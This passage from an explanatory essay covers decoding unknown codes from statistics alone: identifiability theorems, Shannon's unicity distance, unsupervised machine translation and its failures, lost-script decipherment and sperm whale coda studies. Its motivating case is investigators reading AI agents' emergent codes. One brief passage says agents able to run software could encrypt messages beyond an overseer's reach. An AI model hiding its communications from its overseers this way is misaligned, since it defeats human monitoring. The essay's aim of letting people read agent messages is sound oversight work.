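Shrestha and Fu solve this problem by splitting both collections into matching labelled subsets and requiring one translator to match every subset at once. Suppose the temperature log comes from two buildings, one averaging 18 degrees and the other 22, and the decoder knows which building each message and each English report came from. Reflecting the numbers around 18 preserves the first building's curve but moves the second building's average to 14, and no other reflection works for both buildings.

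Formally, the subsets must be "sufficiently diverse", meaning that for any two separate regions of the message space, at least one subset has different probabilities in the two. Let ρ be the chance that a given pair of subsets fails this test. Shrestha and Fu prove that, with I subsets, the method finds the true translator with probability at least 1 − ρ^(I(I−1)/2). If ρ is one half, two subsets give 50%, four give 98% and five give 99.9%. The exponent assumes that different pairs fail independently, which is optimistic when the same subset belongs to several pairs.

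In the experiments, the labels were digit classes, types of shoe, or features such as hair colour that another AI model had identified in pictures of faces. No image was paired with its translation. For agents, the label might be the job they were doing or the time of day. Such labels are a weak form of grounding, and they only help if the decoder can sort the English text in the same way. The idea should also work for symbols, since two symbols that are equally common overall may differ in frequency on a particular job.

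*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) replaced the labels with one paired example, called an anchor. Its theorem treats each message as a list of numbers, or features, and assumes that each input feature affects only a few output features. More precisely, each input must be the only one that all the outputs in some group depend on. For example, if the first output depends on inputs 1 and 2, the second on inputs 2 and 3, and the third on inputs 3 and 1, then input 1 is the only input that the first and third outputs share.

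The proof narrows the possibilities in three steps:

1. Among the translators that match the distributions, the method chooses the one with the fewest input-output connections. An earlier theorem on separating mixed signals then implies that the translator can be wrong only by putting the features in the wrong order or by stretching or flipping each feature separately.
2. Matching the distributions rules out nearly all the stretching. Between two continuous distributions of single numbers, there are at most two smooth invertible maps, one that preserves the order of the values and one that reverses it. With three features, this leaves at most 6 orderings times 8 combinations of flips, or 48 translators.
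3. The anchor eliminates all but the true one. A flipped feature leaves only one value in place, its median, so the anchor would fail to expose the flip only if it had exactly that value. Two exchanged features would escape only if their values in the anchor happened to correspond exactly. For a randomly drawn anchor, the probability of either coincidence is zero.

In a test with two-dimensional points, one anchor reduced the average error from 0.83 to 0.17. One anchor was also enough to translate digits into rotated digits, but Shrestha and colleagues used ten to translate outlines into rotated photographs of shoes. They say the difference arises because real images only roughly meet the assumption and because training does not find the exact optimum. The theorem also assumes unlimited unpaired data and a perfectly accurate anchor.

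The proof does not carry over directly to discrete codes. The first step measures how an output responds to a tiny change in an input, but a discrete input can only jump from one symbol to another, such as from s3 to s13. The third step fails more seriously, because a smooth flip moves every value but one, while swapping two symbols leaves the other 62 in place. An anchor that contains neither swapped symbol is consistent with both dictionaries. If a code used its 64 symbols equally and independently, only about 17% of six-symbol messages would contain at least one of the two.

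In the worst case, all 64 symbols would be interchangeable. A translated message with six different symbols would then settle at most six dictionary entries, leaving at least 58! (about 10^78) possible dictionaries. The decoder would need at least 11 such messages to settle the whole dictionary. Anchors are still very useful for symbols, but the number needed depends on how many ambiguities the statistics leave.

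### Conditions for discrete symbols

Research on speech recognition gives conditions that apply directly to symbols. *A Theory of Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (Wang, Hasegawa-Johnson and Yoo, 2023) gives sufficient conditions both for learning to transcribe speech without paired examples and for training to reach the best solution. Wang and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic languages with three kinds of rules about which units can follow each other. Yang and colleagues point out that this leaves open how large the errors are when training stops short of the best solution.

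Yang and colleagues' condition, that no label's pattern of frequencies is a mixture of the others', is hard to meet when messages are short. It always fails when there are more labels than positions in a message. For example, if the 64 symbols of an agent code stand for 64 words and every message has six symbols, the condition fails whatever the agents talk about.

A code with a fixed dictionary does not need such a strong condition. Yang and colleagues let each label produce many sounds with different probabilities, as a phoneme does. If each word always has the same symbol, it is enough that no two words have the same frequency at every position. Even two words with the same frequency at every position may differ in which words appear near them. Two words are statistically indistinguishable only if swapping them leaves the probability of every message unchanged.

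### How long a log has to be

If a code has no such symmetry, a long enough log should leave only one sensible translation. Claude Shannon calculated the necessary length for ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). In a simple substitution cipher, the key is a table that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. If all 26! possible keys are equally likely, the key's entropy is log₂ 26! ≈ 88 bits. A random string of letters carries 4.7 bits per letter and English carries roughly 1.5, so English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter.

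A wrong key turns the ciphertext into something like a random string. Only about one in 2^(3.2n) random strings of n letters reads as English, so about 2^(88 − 3.2n) wrong keys survive by luck. This number falls to one when n is 88/3.2, or about 28 letters. Shannon called this length the unicity distance:

U = H(K) / D,

where H(K) is the entropy of the key and D is the redundancy per symbol. It agreed well with experience, since puzzles of 30 letters nearly always have one solution and puzzles of 20 often have several. The bounds of Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar form, with the description length of the translator divided by a measure of how much each message gives away.

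For an agent code that relabels 64 known words with 64 symbols, the key has log₂ 64! ≈ 296 bits. The length required depends on how much redundancy remains:

| Code | Key entropy (bits) | Redundancy per symbol (bits) | Symbols needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English letters | 88 | 3.2 | 28 |
| 64 relabelled words | 296 | 2 | 148 |
| 64 relabelled words | 296 | 0.1 | 2,960 |
| 64 relabelled words | 296 | 0 | No number is enough |

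Compression therefore makes a code harder to read, but the effect is modest at first. With six symbols per message, reducing redundancy from 2 bits to 0.1 raises the number of messages needed to read it from about 25 to about 500, which is still a short log. With no redundancy, every dictionary turns the log into equally plausible text, and more messages do not help.

Few practical formats are likely to have zero redundancy. A format with nothing predictable inside a message may still repeat itself from one message to the next, which is also redundancy. Standard file compression is no obstacle to a decoder that recognises it, because the decoder can undo it.

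The formula assumes, among other things, that the decoder already knows the type of cipher, and therefore the list of possible keys. An investigator may not know whether a symbol stands for a word, a phrase or a feature of an image. If the 64 words could be any from a vocabulary of 10,000, the key grows to about 850 bits, and with 2 bits of redundancy per symbol the decoder would need 425 symbols. If the translator could be any neural network with a million 16-bit parameters, the decoder would need 8 million symbols.

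The decoder must also know the statistics of the hidden text. A prior that fits the agents' subject badly gives the true translations too little probability, and this shortfall reduces the usable redundancy by the same amount. If the redundancy is 2 bits per symbol and the prior underrates the correct text by 2 bits per symbol, no usable redundancy is left. For agents that discuss camera angles, a poorly chosen prior could therefore hinder decoding as much as perfect compression would.

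Even when both assumptions hold, the formula only estimates how much ciphertext is needed to rule out most wrong keys. A key that swaps only q and z still produces nearly perfect English, and 28 letters will seldom be enough to reveal the error. No amount of ciphertext can resolve an exact symmetry, such as the one between the left and right faces, however redundant the rest of the code is.

### A unique answer can still be hard to find

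The unicity distance, like the bounds of Goldwasser and colleagues, gives no method for finding the answer. For a substitution cipher, the difficulty of finding it depends on which statistics the decoder uses. If the decoder scores a key only by how common each letter is, each match between a symbol and a letter has its own score, and a standard algorithm quickly finds the best overall assignment. A bigram model, which scores pairs of neighbouring letters, is more informative, but the score for reading s3 as "q" then depends on which symbol the decoder reads as "u", so the decoder can no longer score the matches separately.

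In *Decipherment Complexity in 1:1 Substitution Ciphers*, Nuhn and Ney (2013) proved that finding the best key under a bigram model is NP-hard. They showed that this problem is equivalent to the quadratic assignment problem, in which a planner places factories at sites so as to minimise the cost of moving goods between them. A method that always found the best key in time polynomial in the size of the alphabet would settle one of the main open questions in computer science by proving that P = NP.

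This NP-hardness result concerns the hardest cases. Newspaper readers solve substitution puzzles, and computers routinely solve longer ones. A program can start with a guess based on letter frequencies, swap two letters, keep the change if the text becomes more plausible, and repeat. With 64 symbols, there are only 2,016 possible swaps at each step. The search may get stuck on a key that no single swap improves, but restarting from other guesses often helps. NP-hardness is therefore a reason not to expect guaranteed success on an ordinary agent code with a fixed dictionary, but it is a poor reason to expect failure.

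Encryption is different because its designers try to make every case hard. The Advanced Encryption Standard, a widely used cipher, can use a 128-bit key. English stored at 8 bits per character has about 6.5 bits of redundancy per character, so about 20 characters of ciphertext should be enough to determine the key in principle. Trying every key at a trillion per second would take around 10^19 years, and no published attack makes the search practical. With a one-time pad, which uses a fresh random key as long as the message, the key cannot be determined even in principle, because its entropy grows faster than the message's redundancy.

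Agents that develop emergent codes usually get no reward for hiding anything from a third party, so the codes may be strange, but nobody has designed them to defeat a search. However, agents that can run ordinary software could encrypt their messages, and an investigator with only the log would then have little chance of reading them.

### Quine's doubt that there is a right translation

All these results assume that one translation is correct. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine questioned this in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist translates this as "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. The linguist could ask whether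 this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to decide which word means "same". A rival translator could read that word as "belongs to the same animal as" and still translate "gavagai" as "rabbit part".

Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever be disposed to say and still be incompatible with each other. He also held that no further fact would make one of them right.

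Gareth Evans replied in *Identity and Predication* (1975) that a manual also has to explain how speakers combine words. Suppose speakers accept "white gavagai" for a white rabbit but reject it for a brown rabbit with a white foot. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part and "white" meant white, they should accept it in both cases, because the foot is a white rabbit part. The rival translator can change "white" to "part of a white animal", but then needs another explanation for white paint and white stones. Evans argued that the ordinary translation better explains how speakers understand new combinations. A follower of Quine can answer that this only makes the ordinary manual more convenient. Still, Evans's argument shows that the rival translations are much harder to maintain across a whole language than for a single word.

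The temperature log has a correct reading, which its statistics cannot identify but one look at a thermometer would. Quine, by contrast, let his linguist see the rabbit and question the speakers, and still found no unique translation. Someone who swaps 17 and 23 degrees will believe something false about the room, whereas someone who reads "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" will still expect to see a rabbit. Quine thought rival translation manuals could differ more seriously on theoretical sentences, which are further from anything a speaker can observe. In a log about photographs or room temperatures, a mirror-image error like the swapped temperatures is a greater risk than Quine's ambiguity.

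## Tests on human languages and lost scripts

Researchers can use human languages to test how much these ambiguities matter in practice, because they can withhold the correct translations from a system during training and then use them to grade its output. From 2017, systems trained only on separate collections of French and English text could produce readable translations. The same systems often failed completely when the languages were less alike or the two collections contained different kinds of text.

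### Matching two vocabularies

The first step is to build a dictionary from word embeddings. Software computes a word's embedding, a list of numbers, from the words that tend to appear near it, so words with similar contexts get similar numbers. Treated as coordinates, these numbers place "cat" near "dog" and far from "parliament", and in French they place "chat" near "chien". If the points for the two languages form roughly the same shape, a decoder can rotate one set onto the other and translate each word as the nearest word from the other language.

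Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, found the rotation in three steps, using embeddings of 300 numbers per word:

1. Two programs compete. One applies a rotation W to the source words, and the other tries to tell the rotated source words from real target words. Training adjusts W until the second program can no longer tell them apart.
2. The system collects frequent words that are now each other's nearest neighbours and treats them as a dictionary. It then calculates the rotation that brings these pairs closest together. If the columns of X and Y are the embeddings of the paired words, and the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ is UΣVᵀ, the answer is W = UVᵀ.
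3. Some words lie in crowded regions and are the nearest neighbour of many unrelated words. To reduce false matches, the system scores each pair by 2cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y). Here cos measures how similar two embeddings are, and r is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language.

An unrestricted map could rearrange the points in the ways that mislead CycleGAN. A rotation has much less freedom because it must preserve the distance between every pair of words. The method depends on real vocabularies forming uneven clouds, since any rotation would fit a perfectly round one. Conneau and colleagues failed when they tried to match only the average position and overall spread of the two clouds.

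The full method found a correct English translation for 83.3% of Spanish test words. A version that learned its rotation from 5,000 paired words scored 82.9%, so the pairs didn't improve accuracy for these two languages. For English to Chinese, accuracy was 32.5% without pairs and 42.7% with them.

From English to Italian, the method also scored higher with embeddings trained on Wikipedia (66.2%) than with embeddings trained on general web pages (45.1%). Conneau and colleagues suspect this is because Wikipedia's language editions have similar patterns of words occurring together.

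### From words to sentences

*Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (Lample, Conneau and colleagues, 2017) uses a word-by-word dictionary as the starting point for translating whole sentences. An encoder turns a sentence in either language into lists of numbers, and a decoder turns these into a sentence in the requested language. As with the word embeddings, a competing program is trained to identify the original language from the encoder's output, and training adjusts the encoder until that program fails.

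The translator learns from two exercises. In the first, the software deletes about a tenth of the words in a real sentence and shuffles the rest so that none moves more than three places. The translator must restore the original. This teaches it what normal French and English sentences look like and how to put words in order.

The second exercise is back-translation. One of the French sentences in the experiment was "une femme aux cheveux roses habillée en noir parle à un homme". A cycle goes as follows:

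1. The current French-to-English translator, which at first is only the dictionary, produces "a woman at hair roses dressed in black speaks to a man".
2. The software uses this sentence to train the English-to-French direction. The bad English is the input, and the original French is the correct answer.
3. English sentences go through the same process in reverse. A caption about someone with pink hair might become clumsy French that contains "cheveux" and "rose". The French-to-English direction then learns that the right answer to this is "pink hair".
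4. Both directions have improved, so the software translates both collections again and repeats the process.

The translator gradually learns to produce good text from bad because its own mistakes appear only in the input, while the target output is always a sentence that a person wrote.

The translation improved unevenly. The woman with hair roses became "a woman at glasses" after one round and "a woman at pink hair" after two. The third round produced the correct translation, "a woman with pink hair dressed in black is talking to a man".

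Researchers usually evaluate such systems with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a reference translation. When translating image captions from English to French, Lample and colleagues' system scored 32.8, compared with 8.5 for the dictionary alone and 56.8 for the same network trained on paired sentences. On news it scored 15.1, about the same as the network trained on 100,000 paired sentences.

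Back-translation can improve a rough translator, but it needs one to start with. After one round on the captions, the system scored 27.5. Without the dictionary and the aligned embeddings, it scored 8.8.

Mikel Artetxe and colleagues published a similar system at almost the same time. Their later versions, which Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020) describe in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, find the first word pairs differently. The software lists each word's similarity to every other word in the same language, from highest to lowest. The lists contain only numbers, so the software can compare them across languages and pair the words whose lists are most alike. By 2019, this approach had reached 33.2 BLEU on French-to-English news.

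None of these systems trained on paired sentences, but Lample and colleagues made their two collections by splitting up sentence pairs. For the news experiment, they took the English sentences from 15 million random pairs and the French sentences from the other 15 million. The French collection didn't include the English sentences' own translations, but the two collections still matched almost perfectly in subject, style and period.

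### What makes the method fail

Three studies changed these favourable conditions. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) ran Conneau and colleagues' dictionary method on new languages and new kinds of text in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) tested XLM, a back-translation system that starts from a language model trained on both languages, in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* Marchisio and colleagues tested Artetxe's system. The scores below are percentages of words translated correctly for the dictionary method, and BLEU scores for translation into English for the other two.

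| Study | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Søgaard and colleagues | Finnish instead of Spanish | 81.9% | 0.1% |
| Søgaard and colleagues | Spanish embeddings from a different algorithm | 81.9% | 0.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | Chinese instead of German | 23.8 | 1.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | German UN documents instead of German news | 23.3 | 11.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | Russian UN documents instead of Russian news | 11.9 | 2.3 |
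| Marchisio and colleagues | English web pages instead of UN documents, with French | 27.0 | 3.9 |
| Marchisio and colleagues | English web pages instead of UN documents, with Russian | 21.2 | 0.7 |

The dictionary method also scored about zero from English to Estonian and Greek. Using a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words made no difference, so a shortage of text was not the reason. The method translated 29.6% of words correctly from Estonian to Finnish, a close relative, so Finnish can be aligned with some languages. Finnish nouns have more than ten grammatical cases, so one English noun corresponds to many Finnish forms, and the two clouds have different shapes. Søgaard and colleagues devised a measure of how much the clouds differ. Across eight language pairs, its correlation with the method's accuracy had a magnitude of about 0.89.

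But a method can score zero because its search missed a usable answer, even when the text contained enough information to find one. When Søgaard and colleagues started from words with the same spelling in both languages, accuracy rose to 28.0% for Finnish and 43.0% for Greek. Even without this hint, about one run in ten on the failed languages did roughly as well as on Turkish, which scored 32.7%. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, traced such failures to a first rough alignment that was too poor for the later steps to improve. Their method scored between 13.6% and 55.5% from English to Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai.

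Kim and colleagues found that full translators also depend on their starting point. When the initial language model was trained on only 10,000 sentences, no amount of later back-translation produced a reasonable German translator, but when it was trained on 20 million, another 100,000 sentences were enough to reach 20 BLEU.

Differences in subject matter hurt translation as much as differences between languages did. Marchisio and colleagues started with UN documents that exist in several languages. When they kept both versions of each document but ignored the pairing, French to English translation scored 27.6. When they used different documents for each language, it scored 27.0, so the hidden pairs barely helped. The score collapsed only when they combined French UN documents with English web pages. The web pages themselves were usable, since a system trained on French and English web pages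 scored 22.4.

The French collapse was partly due to chance. In ten runs of the dictionary stage, five dictionaries were almost entirely wrong and five were over 15% correct. When Marchisio and colleagues repeated the whole process and got one of the better dictionaries, the final score was 17.4. Rerunning only the alignment on the same embeddings changed little, so the variation came from how the embeddings had formed. Every run with Russian failed.

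Even a difference in when the texts were written can affect translation. Kim and colleagues first combined recent English web news with 28.6 million Chinese sentences from newspapers published between 1995 and 2008, and translation from English to Chinese scored 1.9. When they replaced the Chinese text with 1.7 million sentences of web news from 2008 to 2018, the score rose to 15.1.

Paired sentences are much more useful than unpaired text. A system trained on 50,000 German–English pairs, together with ordinary text, beat one trained on 100 million unpaired sentences in each language, even though the pairs came from many subjects and the unpaired text was news, like the test.

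### Fluent mistakes

Some errors in Kim and colleagues' study resemble the swapped temperatures. A German headline about Munich in 1856 promised four maps that would change the reader's view of the city. A weaker version of their system translated it as "Austrailia 1856: Eight things that can keep your way to the UK". The system matched "Vier" with a number, but the wrong one, because "four" and "eight" appear in much the same contexts. Back-translation does not correct such a mistake if the system also translates "eight" back into "Vier".

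Their systems also often left words untranslated. A system that copies a sentence and then copies it back recovers the original, so it passes the training exercise perfectly. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two tiny languages, one of lower-case letters and the other of capitals, where the correct translation was to change the case. When each letter and its capital started with the same embedding, the system found this translation in all ten trials. When they started with different embeddings, it succeeded in two. All the runs, including the failed ones, ended with a training error of zero.

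### Newer systems and the meaning of "unpaired"

Researchers now often start from a general language model already trained on text in many languages. Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, trained small models of this kind by back-translation. Before this training, two of them scored about 12 and 14 BLEU between English and French. They had probably learned some of this ability from translated text in their original training data, so back-translation was improving models that could already translate.

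For a harder test, the researchers trained a model with one billion parameters on English and 100,000 sentences of Polish. It started at about 0.2 BLEU, and plain back-translation often failed. Sometimes the model copied its input, and sometimes it gave nearly the same output for every sentence, which made that output useless for learning to translate in the other direction. Making random pairs of English and Polish sentences 2% of the training usually prevented both failures. The random pairs taught the model which language to write in, but when there were too many of them, it learned to ignore the input.

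Aharon and colleagues then trained up to ten models together. Each also learned a different third language, so that the models would make different mistakes. They averaged the models' predictions, trained every model on the resulting translations and repeated the process. The best model outscored one that had trained alone for the same number of extra steps by 1.7 points from English and 0.67 into English on chrF, a 0 to 100 score based on overlapping strings of characters. Averaging helps with errors that the models do not share, but it cannot correct one that they all make. Before this stage, the individual models scored only 4 to 6 BLEU from Polish to English, but they were very small for 2026 and the setup was deliberately simple.

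Researchers still use the older approach for languages that multilingual models do not cover. Zheng (2026), in *Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Monolingual Corpora Only*, trained back-translation systems on 10 million sentences per language and used their output to label words by part of speech. The Portuguese labels were 92.0% correct, a better result than that of a comparable method that used real paired sentences. Zheng's method did best on target languages similar to the ones it translated from. Labelling parts of speech also requires a less accurate translation than conveying what a sentence means.

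"Unsupervised" can now mean three things, a distinction that Yinhan Liu and colleagues drew in 2020 and Marchisio and colleagues repeat. In the strictest sense, the system has no paired text at all. In a looser sense, each of the two languages has text paired with a third. In the loosest, the target language has text paired with some other language, often a relative of the source. A multilingual model by Liu and colleagues produced the first good results on Nepali and Sinhala, where Marchisio and colleagues had scored 0.4 and 0.2 BLEU.

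A modern language model may have seen all of these kinds of text, and outsiders can rarely check. Paradise and colleagues say that people increasingly ask such models directly for translations from rare or invented languages, and that the models sometimes make up the whole translation. Only the strictest sense applies to an emergent code, because nobody has ever translated it or anything related to it. A compact format based on English is less unfamiliar to a language model, which has read plenty of abbreviations and pseudocode.

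Speech recognition without transcripts allows a cleaner test, because the recordings and the text are in the same language and only the sounds need decoding. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level*, cut recordings into pieces of about a syllable, sorted similar pieces into numbered groups and matched the groups to written syllables. On English audiobooks, their system got 21.8% of characters wrong when the text was the recordings' own transcripts, shuffled, and 35.9% wrong when the text came from other books.

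They also measured the effect of unrelated text on a simpler system, which had an error rate of 33.0% when all of its text matched. The rate rose to 39.4% when they replaced half the text with news, 42.8% with Wikipedia and 75.6% with image captions. When captions made up only a quarter of the text, the rate was 37.0%. Apparently, a decoder can tolerate some irrelevant text, and how much depends on how different that text is.

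### Deciphering lost scripts

Cryptanalysts have long treated a foreign language as English in code. Sujith Ravi and Kevin Knight built a translation system on this idea in *Deciphering Foreign Language* (2011). Their model assumes that someone wrote an English sentence and then replaced, dropped, added and moved words to produce a Spanish one. The system searches for the replacement table that makes the Spanish text most probable, an approach much like the maximum-likelihood rule of Goldwasser and colleagues. Lample and colleagues point out that this line of work had succeeded only with short, very common sentences or closely related languages.

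Ancient scripts are closer to the investigator's problem, since nobody alive speaks the language and the texts are limited. In *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment* (2010), Benjamin Snyder, Regina Barzilay and Kevin Knight tested a computer system on Ugaritic, which scribes in what is now Syria wrote on clay tablets more than 3,000 years ago. Scholars had deciphered Ugaritic around 1930, so the researchers could check the system's answers. They gave it a list of Ugaritic words and the text of the Hebrew Bible. They also built in the assumptions that each Ugaritic letter usually corresponds to the same one or few Hebrew letters, and that words in both languages have a stem and sometimes prefixes or suffixes.

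The system matched 29 of the 30 Ugaritic letters to the correct Hebrew ones. Only about a third of the Ugaritic words had a Hebrew cognate (a word with the same origin), and the system found the correct cognate for 60% of those, or roughly a fifth of the vocabulary. The researchers had told the system to compare Ugaritic with Hebrew. Both are Semitic languages, and human scholars had relied on the same relationship.

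Linear B is harder because most of its signs stand for syllables. Palace officials in Crete and mainland Greece used it for inventories, and Michael Ventris showed in 1952 that its language was an early form of Greek. In *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (2019), Jiaming Luo, Yuan Cao and Regina Barzilay trained a network to turn the signs of a Linear B word into Greek letters. Their system matched the whole vocabulary at once and limited how many Linear B words could be matched to the same Greek word. It translated 67.3% of the cognates correctly, and it beat the earlier result on Ugaritic by 5.5 percentage points. But the system was given Greek as the related language from the start, while Ventris had worked on Linear B for years without expecting it to be Greek.

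Linear A, a Cretan script older than Linear B, remains undeciphered. The two scripts share many signs, so scholars can guess how much of Linear A sounded, but the resulting words do not clearly belong to any known language. About 7,400 signs survive, mostly in short inscriptions. That is far more than the unicity distance of a simple cipher in a known language, but nobody knows the statistics of the language behind Linear A. Scholars agree on the meaning of only a few words, including *ku-ro*. It comes at the end of lists, next to a number that is often the sum of the numbers above, so it probably means "total". The arithmetic grounds the word's meaning without help from a related language.

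Luo, Barzilay and colleagues later tried to relax the assumption that a lost language's relative is known. In *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior* (2021), their system scored how close a lost language was to several known ones, so it could help to choose among those candidates but could not identify a relative that was missing from them. It picked out the right relatives for Ugaritic and for Gothic, an extinct Germanic language. They also tested it on Iberian, an ancient language of Spain that scholars can pronounce but not understand. Some have suggested that Iberian is related to Basque, but the results gave no strong evidence for this.

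### The help behind the successes

The successful systems had four kinds of help:

- They had related vocabulary. Hebrew and Greek supplied cognates for the lost scripts. French and English share an alphabet and thousands of words, and many translation systems split both languages into a common set of word pieces, so that names and numbers look the same in each from the start. Kim and colleagues note that clues from spelling do not work between languages with different alphabets.
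- They had similar word statistics. The dictionary method needed both clouds to have nearly the same shape, and even a different embedding algorithm was enough to ruin it.
- They had human texts about the same subjects. The texts that broke Marchisio and colleagues' system were still written by people about human affairs. Two sets of English UN documents shared 54% of their common words, while UN documents and web pages shared 26%.
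- The translation systems had large corpora. This was the help that mattered least once there was a reasonable amount of text. With Kim and colleagues' German system, going from 1 million sentences in each language to 100 million added only about 2 BLEU.

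## Field studies of sperm whales and other animals

Anyone trying to translate sperm whales lacks most of this help. No known language is related to theirs, and no collection of texts describes life a kilometre underwater. At first, researchers did not know which differences between codas might matter. Most of their work has therefore gone into finding the units of the system, and as of December 2026 nobody has translated a coda.

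### Recordings off Dominica

Project CETI (Cetacean Translation Initiative) grew out of a team of marine biologists and computer scientists formed in 2020, according to The New York Times (2024). Most of the codas in its main studies are older recordings from the Dominica Sperm Whale Project, in which the biologist Shane Gero and his colleagues have followed a clan of about 400 whales since 2005.

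*Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (Sharma, Gero and colleagues, 2024) describes how biologists recorded the whales with underwater microphones from boats. From 2014 they also used suction cups and a nine-metre pole to attach tags that recorded sound, depth and movement. They photographed the whales' tails to identify which animals were present. People then played the recordings at various speeds and marked by hand which clicks belonged to which coda. They used the direction a click came from to help decide whether the tagged whale or a neighbour had made it.

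By 2018 researchers had 8,719 labelled codas from at least 60 whales, far fewer than the 127,000 messages that the theory required for a simple 64-symbol code. Only 3,948 codas, all from tags, are labelled with both a time and a speaker, so studies of how these whales respond to each other depend on these codas. Most of the results below use the same tag recordings, so a flaw in them could affect several studies.

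Labelling codas by hand is slow. *Automatic Detection and Annotation of Sperm Whale Codas* (Gubnitsky, Mevorach and colleagues, 2024) presented the first software that finds and labels them automatically. It can distinguish codas from the clicks that whales use for sonar, and can separate two whales that call at once. Microphones off Dominica now record around the clock, so the number of recorded codas should grow quickly. However, a microphone on a buoy doesn't record what a whale was doing when it called.

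### Rhythm, tempo, rubato and ornamentation

Biologists had already sorted the clan's codas into 21 types by the number of clicks and the gaps between them. In the common type 1+1+3, two spaced clicks come before three quick ones. Sharma and colleagues redescribed these types with four features:

- Rhythm is the pattern of gaps after dividing each gap by the coda's total duration. The whales use 18 rhythms.
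- Tempo is the total duration, which clusters around five values.
- Rubato is a gradual change in duration from one coda to the next.
- Ornamentation is an extra click at the end of a coda that otherwise matches its neighbours. About 4% of codas have one.

The evidence for rubato is that a whale's consecutive codas differed in duration by 0.05 seconds on average, compared with 0.08 seconds for random pairs of the same type. Whales also seemed to match the duration of each other's codas. Overlapping codas from two whales differed by 0.099 seconds, compared with 0.129 seconds for codas of the same type that did not overlap. Ornamented codas had twice the usual odds of opening a whale's sequence of calls, and other whales were more likely to start or stop calling after an ornamented coda.

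The New York Times reported 156 distinct codas, while the published paper gives "at least 143 combinations" that whales frequently produce. In principle, 18 rhythms, 5 tempos, an optional ornament and three kinds of rubato (lengthening, shortening or steady) allow 540 combinations, or about 9 bits per coda, compared with 4.4 bits for the 21 older types.

These figures are upper limits, which a code reaches only if every signal is equally common. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2026) note in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference* that the two most common types make up 65% of recorded codas. Because the frequencies are so uneven, a coda's type can carry only about 3 bits. Capacity also doesn't show that codas have meaning, since a person who taps a foot at varying speeds produces many distinguishable signals without meaning anything by them.

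Sharma and colleagues call their chart of combinations a "sperm whale phonetic alphabet", by analogy with the International Phonetic Alphabet, which lists the sounds of human languages. They write that they studied structure, not meaning, and did no playback experiments, in which researchers play a recorded signal to an animal to see how it responds. Taylor Hersh, a bioacoustician then at Oregon State University, told The New York Times that whales might match each other's rubato to strengthen social bonds, as people do with music, which can affect emotions without conveying information. Luke Rendell, a marine biologist at the University of St Andrews, also thought music might be the better comparison. Gero himself said it was unclear whether the whales build anything like a language from these sounds.

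*Alphabet* is a reasonable name for a list of features that combine, but it suggests that whales spell things with them, and the data contain no evidence of that.

### A second look at the same recordings

In *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, Cordivari (2026) reanalysed the data released by Sharma and colleagues, comparing the recordings with surrogates. These are altered copies that keep much of the original pattern of calling but break any direct link between one whale's codas and another's. A pattern that is just as strong in the surrogates is not evidence that the whales were responding to each other.

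Rubato passed Cordivari's test, because durations within one whale's calls changed more smoothly than expected by chance no matter how Cordivari divided the calls into sequences. The link between ornaments and the edges of sequences did not meet the standard that Cordivari had registered in advance, and it appeared only when a silence of 10 to 15 seconds counted as the end of a sequence. Sharma and colleagues had used a 10-second window to define an ornament, so the definition may have helped to create the pattern.

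The evidence that whales match each other's rubato also weakened. Durations of nearby codas from different whales had a correlation of 0.30, but surrogate data with no coupling between the whales fully reproduced that correlation. For instance, two whales might both slow down over the same few minutes without listening to each other.

Cordivari also tested whether whales take turns, which Sharma and colleagues define as one whale beginning a coda within two seconds of the end of another's. This happened in 13.6% of neighbouring codas, compared with the 23.4% expected if the whales called independently. Overlaps were more common than expected, at 25.4% against about 16%. So the whales either call over each other or wait longer than chance predicts, and it would probably be a mistake to read the transcript as a series of questions and answers. Both results assume that the whales were within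 about 750 metres of each other on average, because the tags record when a sound arrives and not when the other whale made it.

### Probing a model that imitates whales

Sharma and colleagues found their features by plotting codas in a new way and looking at them. Beguš, Leban and Gero wanted a method that relied less on what people happen to notice, and trained three neural networks together:

1. A generator receives random noise and a code of five bits, and turns them into a sound.
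2. A second network compares these sounds with real codas and tries to spot the fakes.
3. A third network hears only the generated sound and has to work out the five bits.

The generator does best when each bit changes the sound in a way that is realistic and easy to recognise. Training therefore favours using its few bits for the main ways real codas vary.

The researchers trained the networks on 2,209 codas of the five most common types. They then raised one bit at a time to as much as 12.5, though its maximum in training had been 1, and generated 2,500 codas at each of 22 settings. In the 2023 version of the study, one bit mainly controlled the number of clicks and also made them more evenly spaced. Real codas with many clicks also tend to be regular, and the generator reproduced this pattern even though no coda in its training data had more than five clicks. Two other features that stood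 out concerned the frequencies within the clicks, which biologists had mostly ignored.

The same design has picked out individual words from recordings of human speech, which is the main reason to trust it here. But a network that imitates recordings will use any recognisable variation, such as a hoarse voice or an echoing room in recordings of people, whether or not it means anything to the speakers. Beguš, Leban and Gero accept this limit. They write that their experiment shows causes inside the model, and they make no claim about causes in whales. The method still produces a list of features worth checking, which is useful when nobody knows where to start.

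### Do codas have vowels?

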